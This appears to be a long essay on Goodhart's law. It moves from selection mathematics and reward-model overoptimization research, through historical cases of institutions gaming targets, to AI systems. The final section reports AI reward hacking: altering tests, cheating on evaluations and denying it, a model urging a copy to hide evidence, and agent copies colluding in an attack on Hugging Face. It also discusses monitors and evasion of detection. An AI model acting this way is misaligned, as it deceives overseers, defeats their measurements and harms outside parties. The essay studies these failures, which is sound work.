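The teacher adjusts her own behavior, but much optimization works by selection, producing many candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. A simple form of AI training also works this way. If the measure equals the goal plus an error, the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur.

In the simplest case, a candidate's score is its goal value plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-scoring candidate out of 100 scores about 3.5 and has a goal value of about 1.8. The best-scoring candidate out of a million scores about 6.9 and has a goal value of about 3.4. Searching 10,000 times as many candidates therefore nearly doubles the real gain, although a perfect measure would have found candidates with goal values of about 2.5 and 4.9, respectively.

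Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 gets a perfect score whatever its real quality. With 100 candidates, there is a 1% chance that at least one is of this kind. With a million, there will be about 100 of them, and one of them will win. The table gives the winner's expected goal in three situations. In the last, the candidates that fool the test also do harm, so each has a goal of −5.

| Candidates | Nobody fools the test | 1 in 10,000 fools it | 1 in 10,000 fools it and does harm |
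|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.0 | −2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.0 | −5.0 |

When a candidate's ability to fool the test is unrelated to its quality, a wider search eventually loses the whole gain, but the result is no worse than choosing at random. In general, selection does no worse than chance if the test's error is independent of quality, because a better candidate is then always at least as likely to win as a worse one. It can do worse only if the largest errors tend to occur in bad candidates.

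A distribution's *tail* describes how quickly extreme values become rare. A bell curve has light tails. Wealth has a heavy one, since a few people are thousands of times richer than the average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the effect of selection depends on the tail of the error in the measure. With a bell-curve error, the goal keeps rising as selection gets stronger. When the goal has a maximum and the error has an exponential tail, which is somewhat heavier than a bell curve's, the goal rises and then levels off. With a power-law tail, which is heavier still, the goal rises, drops sharply and ends where it would have been without any selection. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the measure remains an excellent guide.

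Their names for these outcomes refer to the candidates that survive the selection. Goodhart's law is *weak* if a higher score among the survivors no longer indicates a better candidate, and *strong* if it indicates a worse one. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, instead define the outcomes by where the goal ends up as selection gets stricter without limit:

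- In the *benign* case, scores tell the top candidates apart less and less well, but the goal still goes to its maximum. Bell curves produce this result as long as the goal varies more than the error.
- In the *weak* case, the goal stays below its maximum. A heavy-tailed error that is independent of a light-tailed goal has this effect.
- In the *strong* case, the goal falls to its minimum.

So the power-law error that El-Mhamdi and Hoang call strong is weak by the later definition, which is closer to what people worry about.

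In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of a strong case, errors tend to be largest in the worst candidates. Oddly, the goal then falls faster when very large errors are rarer. If the chance of an error above a given size falls eightfold each time the size doubles, doubling the required score cuts the expected goal to an eighth. If that chance falls only fourfold, the expected goal falls to a quarter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which the goal falls without limit, although the error averages zero and is equally variable at every level of the goal.

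A high correlation between proxy and goal is therefore little protection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with heavier-tailed errors and a correlation of 0.99, it can be counterproductive to keep fewer than the top 14% of candidates. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. With a bell-curve error and a correlation of 0.99, by their formula, selection can be as strict as one in 50 billion. These thresholds depend heavily on the assumed shapes of the distributions. In one of their simulations with power laws for both goal and error, the reversal began only when selection reached about one in four million.

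El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation system whose users gradually come to like whatever it shows them. The test used to choose between 100,000 versions of the system overestimated how firmly users hold to their own tastes. Test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with real performance, but the version with the highest score, 61,099, had a real performance of 986, while the best version's was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that systems which change their own surroundings are especially prone to heavy-tailed errors, though they don't offer the simulation as proof that real systems behave this way.

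Maier, Maier and David (2025) are much more pessimistic in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that nobody can write down what people want from a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can know how the errors behave. They consider the strong case a plausible default and call for a fixed limit on how far developers optimize such systems, because developers can't locate the breaking point in advance.

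They are right that the theorems don't show where a gain will turn into a loss. But not knowing the shape of the error is no reason to expect the worst shape, and a heavy tail isn't enough by itself to make the outcome worse than no optimization. Their best argument is that a proxy for human preferences leaves out many things, and the error could grow through any of them. This is Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument, and it works only if at least one of the omitted things can fall very far.

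Demski and Garrabrant describe *quantilization*, a way to limit optimization. The designer starts with a source of options that are safe on average, ranks them by the proxy and picks at random from, for example, the top 1% instead of taking the best. If the proxy's average error across the source is at most 0.01, the expected overestimate for the selected option is at most 0.01 ÷ 0.01, or 1. Choosing from the top 0.1% raises the limit to 10. The method needs a trustworthy source of options. A designer under competitive pressure will also be tempted to keep narrowing the selection, since results may improve until they suddenly collapse.

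### What happened to reward models

Experiments on language models have directly tested how results change as optimization gets stronger. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is a proxy for what people prefer, and developers can optimize it as strongly as they like.

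Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges so that they could measure the true goal cheaply. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, optimized answers against a proxy, and checked them with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept improving.

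They measured optimization pressure by KL divergence, which is zero when a model answers as it did before training and grows as its answers change. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning roughly follows *d*(α − β ln *d*), where α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. The predicted gain rises to a peak, then falls back to zero at about 2.7 times the value of *d* at the peak. Beyond that point, the formula predicts a model worse than the one the developers started with, though a formula fitted to a limited range is unreliable far outside it.

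The result has held up since then:

- Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same curve in newer methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.
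- Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied the usual safeguard, which is a penalty on KL divergence. They proved that with light-tailed errors, loosening the penalty can make the result as good as one likes. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can earn an enormous reward and be no more useful than before training, despite the penalty. The reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors.
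- Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the amount of data. They trained small proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons supplied by a much larger gold model, then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each question.

In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the achievable gain grows with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. It grows slowly, almost as the best of many candidates drawn from a bell curve improves when more are drawn. If the gain followed the square root of the logarithm exactly, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, this rule and a plain logarithm fit the data about equally well (they explain 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation), but the square root fits better for the larger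 proxies.

These findings look inconsistent. If reward models have light-tailed errors, the goal should keep rising, yet the gold score falls. A likely explanation is that the theorem assumes the error is unrelated to the answer's quality. A reward model presumably makes its worst mistakes on answers unlike those in its training data, and stronger optimization produces more of those answers.

Each side predicted part of this curve. Beyond a certain point, harm grows with optimization pressure, as Christiano's view requires. But a developer who stops near the peak keeps most of the gain, and with more data the peak comes at a higher pressure. Developers need an audit measure to find the peak, and these experiments had a perfect one by construction. Outside the laboratory, developers have to use fresh human judgments, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises. Those judgments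 may be much less reliable for a month of an AI agent's work than for a short answer.

### Whether more tools make gaming worse

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) brings the argument back to Holmström and Milgrom. Wang and Huang claim to prove that no better training method can remove reward hacking, and that it gets worse without limit as AI agents gain tools such as web browsers and code editors.

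Wang and Huang's first result assumes that the quality of work depends on many things, that any evaluation covers only some of them, that the agent responds to the evaluation, and that its effort is limited. Under these assumptions, the agent puts too little effort into whatever the evaluation leaves out. The teacher with 10 hours is a special case. Wang and Huang give each agent a number λ between 0 and 1 for how strongly the evaluation drives its behavior, and *b* = 1 corresponds to λ = ½.

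The proof looks sound, but it uses "reward hacking" in a mild sense. An agent that checks its sources less carefully than it should is hacking by this definition, and the result does not imply fraud or sabotage. The loss has a limit here too, because effort is limited and no option does harm. The result is still useful because developers can inspect a reward model, which an employer cannot do with a manager's mind. If the reward model gives more weight to pleasing the user, relative to accuracy, than the developers do, the developers can predict flattery before they release the system.

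The claim about tools is stronger. Each tool adds at least one thing to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact, since an agent might use both correctly but pass the wrong file from one to the other. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tools, so if the evaluation budget grows more slowly than that, the share of the work that anyone checks falls toward zero.

That part follows from the assumptions, but Wang and Huang's conclusion that the harm therefore grows does not. They support it with their first result, which shows only that some distortion exists. To test the claim with the teacher model, suppose one in five pairs of tools interacts, evaluators check one thing per tool, and every aspect of quality is worth twice the square root of the effort spent on it. The last two columns compare the agent's results with the best possible use of the same effort.

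| Tools | Things to check | Share checked | Loss at *b* = 1 | Loss at unlimited *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 53% | 5% | 27% |
| 100 | 1,090 | 9% | 3% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 100,900 | 1% | 0.5% | 90% |

With a moderate reward, the loss shrinks as coverage falls, because fewer rewarded tasks distract the agent and it spends most of its effort as its principal wants. With an unlimited reward, the agent abandons all unchecked work, and the loss grows toward 100%. So in this model, more tools are dangerous only when the agent cares mostly about its score.

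Wang and Huang consider the objection that one overall judgment of the finished work could cover all the interactions. They answer that a single score gives the agent only one piece of information, however sophisticated the judge. But in their own model, the principal's goal is also a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities, so a judge who estimated it accurately would cause no distortion. The difficulty is whether anyone can judge long and complicated work accurately, and the number of scores an evaluation produces doesn't settle that.

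Wang and Huang also conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent will start spending effort on making its work harder to evaluate. Beyond that point, a more capable agent could leave its principal worse off, which is close to what Christiano fears. They say they haven't proved this, and they report no experiments. To test their claim about tools, they suggest giving the same model more and more tools and measuring the aspects of its work that the evaluation ignores.

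## How institutions found and corrected their failures

Gao and colleagues could see where optimization had gone too far because their gold score fell. Ministries and banks have no such score, so people learned that a target had gone wrong from patients, newspapers, bereaved families and, in Volkswagen's case, instruments in a moving car.

The table collects twelve cases from the sections on production targets, public services and companies. The count of years starts at the best estimate of when the target began to distort people's work, and ends when someone outside the organization had solid evidence that it was gaming the target.

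| Case and start | Years to discovery | Who found out | What changed | Did victims recover their losses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI query quota, Chinese device maker, 2025 | Under 1 | Staff, who complained about the time it took | Headquarters halved the quota, but 15 branches still enforced the old one in December | Little to repay |
| Four-hour emergency target, England, 2004 | 2 | Researchers, from a survey of patients | The government lowered the threshold and kept the target | Most patients gained |
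| Ryazan meat pledge, 1959 | Nearly 2 | Party investigators | Moscow made false accounting punishable by prison | No sign of it |
| Great Leap grain reports, 1958 | 2 for the leaders, over 20 for the public | Officials, then demographers | The state cut its grain demands and imported food | No |
| Stafford Hospital, 2005 | 4 | Patients and relatives, then inspectors | Two inquiries | Mostly not |
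| Texas school tests, 1994 | 6 | Researchers, from a national test | Congress extended test targets to every state | No |
| Colombian body counts, 2002 | 6 | Families and human rights groups | The government dismissed 27 officers and soldiers | No |
| Volkswagen diesels, 2008 | 6 | Researchers testing cars on the road | Volkswagen pleaded guilty and bought back or repaired cars | Buyers mostly did, sick children did not |
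| Subprime loans, 1997 | 10 | Investors, when borrowers defaulted | Congress made lenders check that borrowers could repay | Mostly not |
| Wells Fargo accounts, 2002 | 11 | A newspaper | The bank dropped its sales goals | Partly |
| European fuel ratings | Never hidden | Drivers, at the pump | The EU adopted a more realistic test | Buyers came out ahead, the climate did not |
| Software sales commissions | Never hidden | Everyone in the trade | Nothing | Customers gained |

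Discovery took six years or more in five of the ten dated cases, though somebody usually knew much sooner. Inspectors found fake receipts in Ryazan within months, Wells Fargo's managers knew from 2002, and patients at Stafford complained throughout. But no one person had the evidence, the power to act on it and a reason to do so.

### Audits that the agents can't touch

An independent audit works fastest when the people under pressure to meet a target don't handle the data. Chinese cities used to run their own air monitors and report the readings, although the central government judged local officials partly on air quality. From 2012 it installed automatic stations that sent their readings straight to Beijing. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone et al., 2022) compared readings just before and just after each city switched. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of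 particles in the air, jumped by 35% and stayed up. Pollution can't have risen that much overnight in city after city, so the old figures had been too low. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose, which suggests that people had been protecting themselves less than they would have with accurate readings.

Automation exposed cheating but also shifted it to the monitoring equipment. In 2016, officials in Xi'an stuffed gauze into air-quality monitors to filter the air before it was measured, and a court later jailed several of them.

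The police forces of England and Wales record crimes themselves, so a force with a target for cutting crime could meet it by not recording some of the crimes reported to it. Statisticians could check the police figures against a large household survey that asks people which crimes they have suffered, and by 2013 they had noticed that the police figures were falling faster than the survey's. That year a London constable, James Patrick, told a committee of MPs that officers were leaving crimes out or downgrading them. In 2014 the police figures lost their status as accredited statistics because of doubts about the data, according to the Scottish Police Authority's (2024) reply to an information request.

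Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMIC) then audited all 43 forces. HMIC's *Crime-recording* (2014) estimates from a sample of 6,880 reported crimes that the police were failing to record 19% of all crimes reported to them, or more than 800,000 a year. The share was 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offences. Inspectors also reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel a crime record and found 664 wrong, including more than 200 for rape. Victims whose crimes were not recorded had no right to certain kinds of support.

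How much of this was gaming is less clear. The inspectors looked for hard evidence of dishonest manipulation and found relatively little. Public Sector Executive, a trade magazine, reports that in HMIC's survey of over 17,000 officers and staff, 39% of those who decided whether to record a crime mentioned performance and other pressures. Some forces admitted that chasing targets had distorted their decisions in the past, but HMIC mainly blamed poor supervision and ignorance of the rules. The government had already scrapped the national police targets in 2010, so either the habits persisted after the targets ended or many of the omissions had little to do with them. HMIC thought instincts "bred of a past regime" would take time to change.

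Repairs were quick where chiefs took the problem seriously, as in Kent and Merseyside, which HMIC praised for rapid improvement. Elsewhere, repairs took a decade of repeated inspections. Inspectors audited forces one by one from 2016, and in May 2024 Humpherson (2024), who heads the Office for Statistics Regulation, wrote that forces had made "significant improvements" and that he had more confidence in the data. The figures were still not accredited, and his office called its review a first step toward accreditation. The inspectorate, now called HMICFRS, has since found in *How effectively do the police record crime?* that forces still don't record stalking, harassment and minor assaults well enough. On average they record and classify only 78.1% of crimes within 24 hours, according to Police Professional's *Improvements in how forces are recording crime, but too many left unrecorded*.

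### Newspapers, courts and voters

Whistleblowers often suffered for what they did. Ryazan's dignitaries called Evtiukhin a drunkard, Mao dismissed Peng Dehuai, and Patrick left the police within a year of his evidence. A free press helps because it can publish evidence that managers would bury. Even so, Wells Fargo kept its sales goals for three years after the first newspaper article.

Only the courts and regulators held anyone to account. They did best for people who had a contract and a loss they could prove, such as owners of diesel cars rigged to pass emissions tests. The parents of a child with asthma, by contrast, can't show which car's exhaust caused an attack. Courts also depend on the support of those above them, as the short-lived Soviet crackdown on false reports showed.

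Elections did surprisingly little to expose or correct these failures. Colombians re-elected Uribe in 2006, while the killings were under way. Most voters knew nothing about them, and the victims came mainly from poor families. The threat of losing office probably helps more indirectly than directly, because governments that can lose power tend to tolerate newspapers and statistical offices that contradict them.

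Night lights seen from satellites brighten as an economy grows, and governments can't easily fake them. The economist Luis Martínez compared them with official growth figures in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022). For the same increase in light, more authoritarian governments reported more growth. He estimates that autocracies overstate annual growth by roughly a third, so a true rate of 3% is reported as about 4%. The gap is larger when governments have more reason to exaggerate, and it appears only in the parts of GDP that rest on the government's own information and that outsiders can't easily check. Lights are an imperfect guide to output, and countries differ in how they use electricity, but those differences wouldn't obviously explain why the gap is limited to those parts of GDP.

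China's air monitors show that an autocracy can correct false figures, in this case because the central government wanted to know how much pollution its cities were hiding. But when a national government inflates its own growth rate, there is no higher authority to demand the truth, and satellite data have exposed the exaggeration without ending it.

### Competition from above

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, offer a general theory of what drives these failures and what limits them. They describe a regulator that has a goal and rewards or selects agents by a proxy. The proxy comes under pressure to diverge from the goal when it has consequences for the agents and there are many ways to raise it that don't serve the goal equally well. This can happen without any intent to cheat. For example, many female birds and fish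 prefer redder males, apparently because the red pigment is a sign of fitness. Some male fish have evolved a different pigment that may take fewer resources to produce, and some male birds have feathers whose structure makes the same pigment look brighter.

John and colleagues argue that the gap between a proxy and its goal stays limited when the regulators using the proxy are themselves under selection. In mate choice, for example, females that fall for a false signal should leave fewer healthy offspring. In their business example, a sales department rewards staff for the number of calls they make, so staff hang up early to make more. Revenue falls, and managers must fix the measure or risk bankruptcy. They call this a *proxy cascade*, in which each level's proxy becomes the goal of the level below and competition at the top limits gaming throughout the chain. This may also explain why Soviet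 mills could keep making sheet steel too heavy, since no customer could drive them out of business.

The cascade protects only what the top-level measure includes. Volkswagen's fraud helped sell cars, and Wells Fargo's customers couldn't leave over accounts they didn't know they had. Pressure from the top level can also be weak. The software vendor in Larkin's study lost revenue to badly timed discounts, but its rivals paid their salespeople in much the same way. John and colleagues note that economists tend to treat a business practice's survival as evidence that it is optimal, and warn that markets may not have had time to penalize it.

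Competition sometimes makes a correction hard to sustain. Princeton University tried to stop grade inflation, but no other university followed, so its more honest grades made its students look worse than students elsewhere. Students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually gave up.

### Repairs that start the next round

People can game a repaired measure too. John and colleagues use the term *proxy treadmill* for the cycle in which agents find a way around a measure, the regulator responds, and the agents start searching again.

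Their clearest example is pregnancy. A mother's body once relied on one of her own hormones as a sign that an early embryo was viable. Embryos evolved a mimic of that hormone, which raised their chances of survival whatever their quality. Mothers' bodies came to require more of the mimic, and embryos came to produce more of it, in a form that lasts longer in the blood. Embryos now produce an enormous amount, which may be little better as a sign of viability than a small amount used to be.

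The cycle typically makes the measure unstable, raises the required score, and makes the system of measurement more elaborate. All three happened as Soviet planners kept adding targets, and the gauze in Xi'an's air-quality monitors fits the same pattern.

Oliver Braganza, who helped develop the theory, says in the University of Bonn interview that combining several proxies almost always helps, particularly if they measure different aspects of the goal, because a trick that raises one score is then more likely to lower another. But every measure takes time away from the work. Braganza's father, who worked in a hospital for many years, saw the ratio of administrators to medical staff keep rising. Braganza cites the historian Jerry Muller, who argues that institutions must at some point resist the impulse to control behavior. That means fewer measures, less competition, and more reliance on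 people's wish to do their jobs well.

### When conscience isn't enough

Braganza's *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (2022) simulates 100 people who compete on a proxy. Each has a talent and a way of working that lies between pure devotion to the proxy and pure devotion to the goal. In the main version, 10 units of effort aimed purely at the goal produce 10 units of the goal and about 7 of the proxy. The same effort aimed purely at the proxy produces about 7 units of the goal and 10 of the proxy. To match the score of a rival devoted purely to the proxy, a person devoted purely to the goal must therefore work about 1.4 times as hard. The model's penalty for effort rises with the square of effort, so that person bears about twice the penalty for the same score.

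In every round, people choose how hard to work. Anyone who ranks below a cutoff risks losing their place to a newcomer, who copies the methods of someone above the cutoff, with small variations.

Some competition helped, because people worked harder and the talented kept their places. The goal did best when about 60% of people were below the cutoff. With a harsher one, people who cared about the goal became discouraged or lost their places even when they were very talented. Methods drifted toward the proxy, total effort fell and people were less happy. (The people are invented, so the 60% is no guide to how many scientists or teachers should fail.)

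The people in Braganza's model also have a conscience, meaning that they get satisfaction from serving the goal. An earlier model of science by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath didn't include this. In their model, careless methods took over although no scientist chose to cut corners, because careless laboratories published more and so trained more successors. In Braganza's model, conscience can stop the drift before people are completely devoted to the proxy, but it doesn't bring them back to the goal, and the best level of competition is lower in the long run. He calls this outcome *lock-in*, in which many people can agree that the measure is bad and still be unable to ignore it.

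Critics have complained about studies with too few subjects since at least 1962. Such studies are more likely to miss real effects, and a larger share of their positive findings are false. *A simple model suggesting economically rational sample-size choice drives irreproducibility* (Braganza, 2020) reports that studies in various fields of neuroscience had on average an 8 to 31% chance of detecting the effect they were looking for, although researchers generally aim for 80%.

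His model suggests why. Suppose one in five of a laboratory's ideas is right, real effects are of medium size, journals accept only positive results, and each publication brings in enough money to test 200 pairs of subjects. A study with 64 pairs has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. It produces a publishable result 20% of the time, including false alarms, so on average it brings in enough money to test 40 pairs, which is less than it costs. A study with four pairs has only about a 9% chance of detecting a real effect and produces a publishable result about 6% of the time, but on average it brings in enough to test 12 pairs. The laboratory therefore makes money on small studies and loses money on large ones, although about two-thirds of the positive findings from the small studies will be false.

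In the model, outcomes improve in almost every case when journals also accept well-supported negative results. This would fix what scientists are rewarded for, which sixty years of appeals to their conscience have not done.

Outright fraud in science is growing too. Paper mills are businesses that sell fabricated papers, or a place in the list of authors, to researchers who need publications. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly* (2025), Reese Richardson and colleagues estimate that the number of suspected paper-mill products doubles every 1.5 years, while retracted papers double every 3.3 years. At those rates, after six years there would be 16 times as many suspected papers but only about 3.5 times as many retractions. When indexes drop a corrupted journal, the brokers who sell these papers move to another.

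Their estimate covers only papers that somebody has reason to suspect, and better detection could account for part of the growth. Still, correction is falling behind even though science has independent reviewers, a free press and many honest people. The universities that count publications and many of the publishers that charge for them have little immediate reason to want fewer publications.

### What decided the speed

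Institutions corrected failures within about two years when the failures hurt the institution that had set the target, or when its leaders wanted accurate figures. Corrections took four to eleven years when the failures hurt outsiders who needed a journalist, a researcher or a lawyer to be heard. When everyone who could change a measure was comfortable with it, as with software commissions, discovering the failure did not lead to a correction.

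Christiano's argument implies that sophisticated gaming by strong organizations should last longest, and the table loosely fits this. The gaming at Wells Fargo and Volkswagen lasted far longer than the gaming in Ryazan. But the Colombian killings were crude and went on for six years, and outsiders with modest budgets exposed both companies. Sophistication seems to have delayed discovery but not prevented it.

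The speed of a correction also has to be judged against the harm. The Chinese leadership began to reverse its policies after about two years, which was fast compared with the other cases in the table but far too slow to protect the villages.

### Failures that nobody found

The table leaves out failures that are still hidden, so it makes discovery look quicker than it is. Suppose each gamed target has a 10% chance of being discovered in any year, so that discovery takes ten years on average. Ten years after the gaming began, about 35% of cases would still be hidden, and the discovered ones would have taken less than five years to find on average. As with extinctions that leave no historians, the missing cases are not a random sample, because they are likely to be those with the best-placed culprits and the victims least able to make themselves heard.

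There is also a bias the other way, because failures that are corrected quickly can leave nothing for historians to write about. For example, a manager might notice after a week that a bonus is backfiring and cancel it. Nobody knows how many such corrections there are, so the typical time to correction might be longer or shorter than the table suggests.

Systematic checks avoid much of this problem because the people who run them look everywhere instead of waiting for a scandal. Jacob and Levitt's search of Chicago's classrooms, HMIC's audit and China's automatic monitors all worked this way, and each revealed much more widespread inaccuracy than the known scandals had suggested. None uncovered a hidden catastrophe, but in each case somebody in authority had supplied the data or ordered the check, and the worst failures may well be in places where nobody in authority would do either.

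## How AI systems differ from organizations as optimizers of proxies

Institutions usually discovered a failed target because somebody inside objected or an outsider could easily check the work. AI systems may weaken both protections, but developers can also record, test and alter an AI system far more thoroughly than any ministry could a factory director. Incidents and experiments from 2025 and 2026 provide evidence of both.

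AI systems also come to cheat through a different process. A bonus gives an employee a reason to cheat, but the employee can refuse, whereas training changes the AI system itself. Much of the evidence comes from programming, and *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual setup. Developers choose a bug that programmers have already reported and fixed in a public software project, restore a copy of the project to its state before the fix, and ask an AI agent to fix the bug. The agent is rewarded if its version passes a set of hidden tests.

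Passing the tests is a proxy for repairing the code correctly. A coding agent can also pass by altering the tests, writing code that recognizes the test inputs, or finding the original repair in the copied project. If passing earns the reward, training reinforces these tricks just as it would a correct repair.

### Conscience

Gaming a target on a large scale in an organization takes many people, and some of them object. Evtiukhin wrote to Khrushchev about Ryazan's missing meat, and James Patrick told MPs that crimes were missing from London's police figures. Both judged the figures by standards they hadn't learned from the target. An AI system gets its standards from the same developer whose rewards it may learn to game, so it may not keep those standards when violating them earns more reward.

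Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published evidence in November 2025 that when a model learned reward hacking in training, the behavior spread to other kinds of misconduct. *AI 作弊率测试出炉*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, mentions a similar finding in research that Anthropic published in August 2026. This is level 3 on the severity scale because training on the proxy made the model less trustworthy, although the harm occurred in an experiment.

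The finding favors the view that past failures understate the danger. It also gives some support to the view that organizations are a poor guide to AI systems, since the multitask model predicts that rewarded workers will neglect unmeasured work but doesn't predict that they will become less honest in general.

One possible remedy is to tell the system during training that exploits are welcome, much as a bank might hire someone to test its vault. The system is then no longer practicing disobedience when it finds an exploit. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) compares instructions that range from a request to hack at every opportunity to a warning that only dangerously misaligned AIs would hack.

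Current systems often conceal their cheating, as people do. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes incidents at OpenAI in which the model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehavior.

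These findings count against relying on a model's honesty, but human conscience has a mixed record too. Thousands of Wells Fargo employees opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for, and people who spoke up often faced retaliation. An AI system has no job to lose by reporting a problem. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) describes an experiment in which coding agents can report a faulty test instead of exploiting it, a rough equivalent of whistleblowing. In some versions, the agents also get a written policy that counts a solution as reward hacking if it wouldn't work on unseen inputs or in a different test environment. If such channels work, reports could become routine, but only from systems trained to use them.

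### Many copies, acting quickly

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity problems, some of which had no solution. About 1,200 agents cooperated to cheat, and about 700 of them joined an attack on a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited three investigators from METR, who judged that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

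Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes agents that accepted their own failure for the benefit of the group. One wrote "We should obey collective", stalled, then ran an experiment that would make its own attempt fail. The agents cooperated far more readily than Kirov's officials, whose distrust of one another may have kept their fraud small. This supports the fear that copies of one AI system can cooperate more easily than people can.

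The case is level 3. The test was meant to measure the agents' abilities, but it harmed a company that had no part in it. The case falls short of level 4 because the damage seems to have been repairable.

The agents also acted faster than anyone reviewed their work. According to OpenAI's account, the attack ran from July 11 to July 13, Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI realized on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. The victim found the attack before the developer did, as customers and patients often had in older cases. OpenAI's discovery was very quick by the standards of those cases, but it came a week after the attack ended.

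Running copies of one model also helps the overseer. If 700 employees had joined a fraud, the company would have had to investigate and replace each of them, whereas a developer can change one model and replace every copy. But a mistake in the repair would also reach every copy. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on shared models. Competition between developers provides some protection if their models have different faults.

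### Overseers who can't keep up

Soviet planners knew less about a factory than its director did, but they could understand a tally of nails. People overseeing AI may be unable to follow its work at all. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) points out that this problem is old, since people often hire an agent because they lack the agent's skill. He thinks AI makes it worse, because AI agents may work at superhuman speed and scale and act in ways nobody anticipated. He cites other legal scholars on the difficulty of supervising systems built to outperform their supervisors.

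METR ran into a version of this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities. It usually measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup, and the measured time horizon depended on how METR counted the cheating.

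| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't regard any of them as robust. The middle estimate has a wide interval because discarding the cheating left no data for several of the longest tasks.

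METR still concluded that the model wasn't far more capable than competing models, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. English hospitals likewise supplied much of the data behind their own ratings. METR had no sign that the scores were wrong, but data are weaker evidence in an audit when the audited party supplies them.

The cheating is level 2, since the model gets a passing score without doing the work. It supports Christiano's fear that AI systems will spoil the measures overseers depend on, because developers use estimates of a model's ability to decide how much caution it needs. However, METR could produce three different estimates only because it had caught much of the cheating. It is sometimes easier to check whether a model is cheating than to measure how capable it is.

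The Hugging Face attack was harder to investigate because the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. At one minute each, a person would need about 29 working weeks to read them. The investigators therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They found AI agents unreliable at this kind of investigation. They had noticed no lying in the model's analysis, but wrote that "we are not confident we would have detected it if it occurred".

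Kolt considers using AI agents to monitor other AI agents promising but potentially dangerous, because the monitors can have the same faults as the systems they watch. They could also make people trust AI agents more, so that a failure spreads further. Soviet inspectors did not have to use staff from the factories they were investigating, although local party bosses had nearly as strong a conflict of interest. Using a different developer's model as the monitor would remove at least the most obvious conflict, and investigators can check samples of its work by hand.

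### Logs and tests

Unlike Volkswagen's engineers, whose thoughts nobody could read, many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can save it along with every action. Because METR's investigators had this record, they could quote the agent that stalled. OpenAI avoids penalizing its models for what they write in their reasoning, since a model punished for writing down a plan to cheat might learn to leave the plan out.

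METR finds GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behavior partly reassuring. The model cheated openly enough for people to see it, and OpenAI found and reported incidents from its own monitoring, so METR thinks worse tendencies would probably have been noticed too. METR also warns that it could become more worried if later models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to evade detection. GPT-5.6 Sol already produced a good deal of reasoning about the test environment.

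Developers can also plant loopholes to catch AI systems cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) puts them in 89 realistic coding tasks and uses software to record any use of one, so nobody has to judge afterward whether the agent cheated. The paper releases records of 2,225 attempts, 25 for each task. It also varies how much the instructions reveal about the loophole, to test whether that reduces hacking. A school district could leave out an answer key to see which teachers used it, but it could hardly repeat the test 25 times with the same teacher.

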